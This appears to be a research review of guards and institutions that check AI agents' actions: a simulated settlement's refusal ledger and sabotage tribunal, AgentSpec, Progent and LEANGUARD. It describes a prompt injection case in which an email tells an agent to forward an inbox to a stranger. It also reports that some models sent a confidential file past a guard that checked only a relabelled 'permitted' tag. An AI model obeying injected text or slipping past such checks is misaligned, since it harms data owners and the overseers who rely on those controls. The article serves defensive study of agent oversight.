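- The institution never accepts the same piece of work twice.
- It never accepts a claim to have completed a duty if its own record of progress contradicts the claim.

All five held in every run. The ledger also accepted plenty of valid work, including more than 300 actions in each quiet run with language-model agents, which matters because a ledger that refused everything would satisfy all five too.

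### Impaired, restarted and replaced

In the first set of runs, the researchers disabled parts of the original agents. The most damaging change removed the filter that selects which observations become lasting beliefs. The average number of stored beliefs rose from 817 to 44,021, and accepted actions in a simulated week fell from 16.7 to 5.7. No agent attempted an invalid action in any of the 21 runs, so this set did not test the refusals.

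Next, the researchers shut agents down mid-task and started fresh sessions ten simulated minutes later. The new sessions learned their duties from the institution. In all three runs, the first accepted action came twenty minutes after the shutdown, and no completed work entered the ledger twice.

A language model, deepseek-v4-flash, then replaced all five agents. It received only the institution's messages and kept no memory of its own, so a restart erased all the information it had. The twelve runs covered four situations, with three runs each, and one situation included a restart. The agents made 2,581 claims to have completed a duty, and none was false.

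Because every claim was true, the ledger never had to reject one, so that result doesn't show that it would reject a false claim. Marsden and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the fifth property as having held without being tested under load.

The language-model agents also responded better to refusals. When another agent had reserved something they needed, they stopped trying after one, one and three refusals in the three runs, while the original agents tried 42, 41 and 39 times under the same conditions. The researchers had named this beforehand as the comparison most likely to go against their design. They do not claim that the model stopped because it understood the reason for the refusal, since its slower pace might also explain the difference.

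### Nine hundred futile actions

In the last experiment, an outside adviser told the original agents about a load of ore that had never existed. The researchers scripted this falsehood because the language model acting as adviser had made no claims at all in 266 earlier consultations. They varied only how the agents treated the adviser:

| Treatment of the adviser | Futile actions in each of three runs | Accepted |
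|---|---|---|
| Trust | 961, 837, 877 | 0 |
| No check on its claims | 884, 992, 897 | 0 |
| Distrust | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The institution refused all 5,455 resulting attempts, so the false belief never entered the settlement's history. (The table adds up to 5,448 because the researchers could not fully trace seven attempts to the falsehood.) In each run where agents believed the falsehood, they made about 900 futile attempts. In another experiment, the agents formed a false belief on their own during a simulated sleep phase, and the institution refused an average of 828 attempts per run.

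Refusing invalid actions thus protects the record but does not correct the agent. An operator who has to process those attempts could limit repeated ones or charge for them, which would give the agent's owner a reason to repair it. Better explanations alone would not have helped the original agents. When the researchers replaced the specific reasons with a general failure signal, the agents retried about as often, 39 times instead of 42. They also completed more valid actions that week, 24 instead of 16, and the researchers could not identify why.

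### Who cut the supports?

In the other half of the study, which concerns blame, the researchers kept the original agents unchanged and altered how the institution investigates collapsed mine faces. Saboteurs cut the supports unseen at night, and the face collapses days later. A tribunal, which is also an ordinary program, works through a fixed list of evidence and either gives a cause or leaves the collapse unexplained.

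Tool marks can show that somebody cut the supports, but the examiner looks closely for them only if the collapse was unexpected. If there was already a warning about the face, the tribunal turns to weaker evidence, such as a belief that somebody neglected its maintenance, and may blame an innocent agent. At first, the tribunal could not distinguish an old warning from one that had appeared overnight.

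The researchers corrected this with a rule on provenance, the record of where evidence came from. Each warning now carries the reading it replaced, so a sudden change prompts a close examination. They compared the two versions on 107 verdicts about faces that saboteurs really had cut:

| | Sabotage identified | Unexplained | Innocent agent blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 35 | 28 | 44 |
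| With the rule | 75 | 28 | 4 |

Both versions reached a verdict in 79 cases, so an operator who counted only verdicts would have seen no difference. The researchers also made the rule fail in a growing share of cases. When it failed in half of them, false attributions rose from 4 to 39 of 102, while one of the institution's routine health checks gave a more reassuring result.

The researchers repeated the comparison with ten new random starting points. False attributions fell in five of them and stayed the same in the other five.

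### Before an institution punishes

A tribunal can correctly identify sabotage and still not know whom to fine. In this settlement only an eyewitness could name the saboteur, and these runs had no eyewitnesses. If the first version had fined every agent it blamed, it would have fined 44 innocent agents and no saboteurs. In the condition (p − q) × F ≥ G, *p* would have been zero and *q* positive, so a larger fine would only have made matters worse. The provenance rule brings *q* close to zero but cannot raise *p*.

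The inhabitants' beliefs were weak evidence, and they did the most damage when the tribunal had nothing better. When the tool marks were illegible, the tribunal blamed innocent agents in 60 of 102 cases if it could consult those beliefs. If it could not, it left all 102 cases unexplained and blamed nobody. An institution that punishes therefore needs a verdict of "unexplained" that carries no sanction, and it must not treat a high number of such verdicts as a fault.

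The researchers then added a truthful eyewitness to the night-time cuts. The tribunal now named the saboteur in 16 of 107 cases, and no verdict that rested on a witness named the wrong agent. But with illegible tool marks, it still blamed innocent agents in 55 other cases. If an operator fined agents only on first-hand evidence, *p* would be 15%, and deterring a violation that gains an agent 100 would take a fine of about 670. The witness was also truthful by design, unlike the competitors who filed false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations.

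Refusing an invalid action avoids most of this difficulty, because the institution can identify the agent that submitted it and act before any harm occurs. This advantage does not extend to sabotage, where nobody sees the action and the tribunal has to reconstruct it. The tribunal does so less cautiously than Criado and Such's monitor, which accuses an agent only if no lawful explanation remains.

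### Written rules for tool calls

Outside simulations, language-model agents usually act through tools, which are programs that send an email, run code or transfer money. A tool call consists of the tool's name and arguments, such as a recipient and an amount, so software can check the call before it runs.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such checks. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to test, and the response. In the paper's example, if an agent is about to transfer money to someone who is not a family member, the software asks the user to confirm. Other rules stop the agent, make it reconsider, or perform a different action.

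The researchers tested hand-written rules on an agent that they asked to write and run risky programs. They report stopping over 90% of unsafe executions, but the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% if two categories are excluded in which the agent had not made the mistake the rule looks for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, so about one in six alarms was false.

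For a household robot, the rules prevented every dangerous task in the test, such as pouring water onto a laptop, but the robot also completed fewer safe tasks (54.26%, down from 58.62%). Checking a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole task, though asking a person to confirm takes much longer. The results depend on who writes the rules. A rule that a language model wrote to prevent harmful pouring banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

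AgentSpec lets an action proceed unless a rule applies to it, whereas Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every call that no rule allows. Progent is mainly meant to stop attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one email tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent may try to obey, but the rules for this task do not allow it to send email. The call fails, and the agent can go on with the summary.

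A language model writes these rules for each task and revises them as the agent learns more, so an attacker might target this model as well as the agent. Progent therefore uses a logic solver to check whether each revision would allow anything that the existing rules block. If it would, somebody has to approve the revision, which was necessary for 6% of revisions. Otherwise, the revision takes effect at once.

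| | AgentSpec | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| What the software checks | Chosen events, against conditions in a rule | The name and arguments of every tool call |
| An action that no rule covers | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Measured protection | 333 of 422 risky programs flagged | Successful attacks cut from 39.9% to 1.0% in one test and from 70.3% to 3.9% in another |
| Useful work | Safe robot tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26% | About the same as without the checks |
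| Overhead | 1 to 3 milliseconds per check | Approval for 6% of rule revisions |

The two rows of results are not directly comparable because one test used risky user requests and the other used hidden attacks. Progent's figures also come from a demanding setting in which the software automatically approved every revision to the rules. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded in the first test.

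Shi and colleagues repeated that test with different models as the agent. Against two models with strong defences of their own, 6.8% and 4.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% and 0.3% with it. The success rate also varied visibly with the model that wrote the rules, but it stayed below 5%. The check works the same way whichever model is acting, but it can only be as strict as its rules. It also cannot stop an attack that uses permitted calls, such as one that gets the agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

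### What a refusal does to the task

An agent whose action is refused can change its plan, give up or keep trying. *LEANGUARD* (2026) measured the effect of refusals using rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. None of the 1,702 calls that the guard blocked took effect. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 70.9% when refusals came with feedback, and 68.9% when they did not. The difference between the first two rates could be due to chance. Reasons therefore seem more useful to language models than they were to the settlement's original agents, but the effect of the guard with feedback varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 percentage points to a loss of 6.5.

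Retries after refusals also lengthen conversations, by 19% to 28% with a system called ToolGuard, according to *PolicyGuard* (2026). But *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that checks can raise the number of completed tasks, because they stop errors that would silently corrupt a database and make the task impossible to finish.

### No agent looked for a way round

The settlement experiment gives only limited evidence about capable agents. Marsden and colleagues tested their own system and have not yet released the software needed to repeat the work. They ran each condition in the experiments on changed agents only three times and used only one language model, at one speed. Most of the refusals came from the original agents, which repeated the same invalid attempt hundreds of times. This shows that the institution can reliably refuse one kind of invalid action, but a capable opponent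 would try many kinds.

No agent had a goal that rewarded it for getting around the institution, and the researchers leave open whether the five properties would still hold if one did. The institution's information was also always correct, because it checked each attempt directly against the simulated world. By contrast, a real warehouse system might still list a load as present after somebody has moved it.

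Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, tested what happens when a guard relies on the wrong record. An agent at one organisation holds a confidential file. A specialist at another organisation would do the job better, but the file may be sent there only after approval or an authorised removal of sensitive content. One guard checks the file's current label, which routine reformatting or relabelling can change to "permitted". A second guard checks the original restriction and any formal approvals.

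In 96 episodes designed to expose this weakness, the first guard let through 22 violations and the second none. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the 22 and Mistral Small 4 the other four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini committed none. An operator who tested only the last two models would not have found the weakness in the first guard. Nobody told the agents to look for a loophole, although their instructions mentioned that the guard checked the visible label.

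Agents could usually still complete the task when the sound guard blocked them. Across the whole experiment, it blocked at least one attempt in 51 episodes, and in 44 of those the agent finished the task by a permitted route. Unlike the ban on collusion in the Cournot market, a detailed written rule also worked well, with no attempted violations in 384 episodes. But the written rule depends on each new model following it, whereas the sound guard stopped the models that tried to break the restriction.
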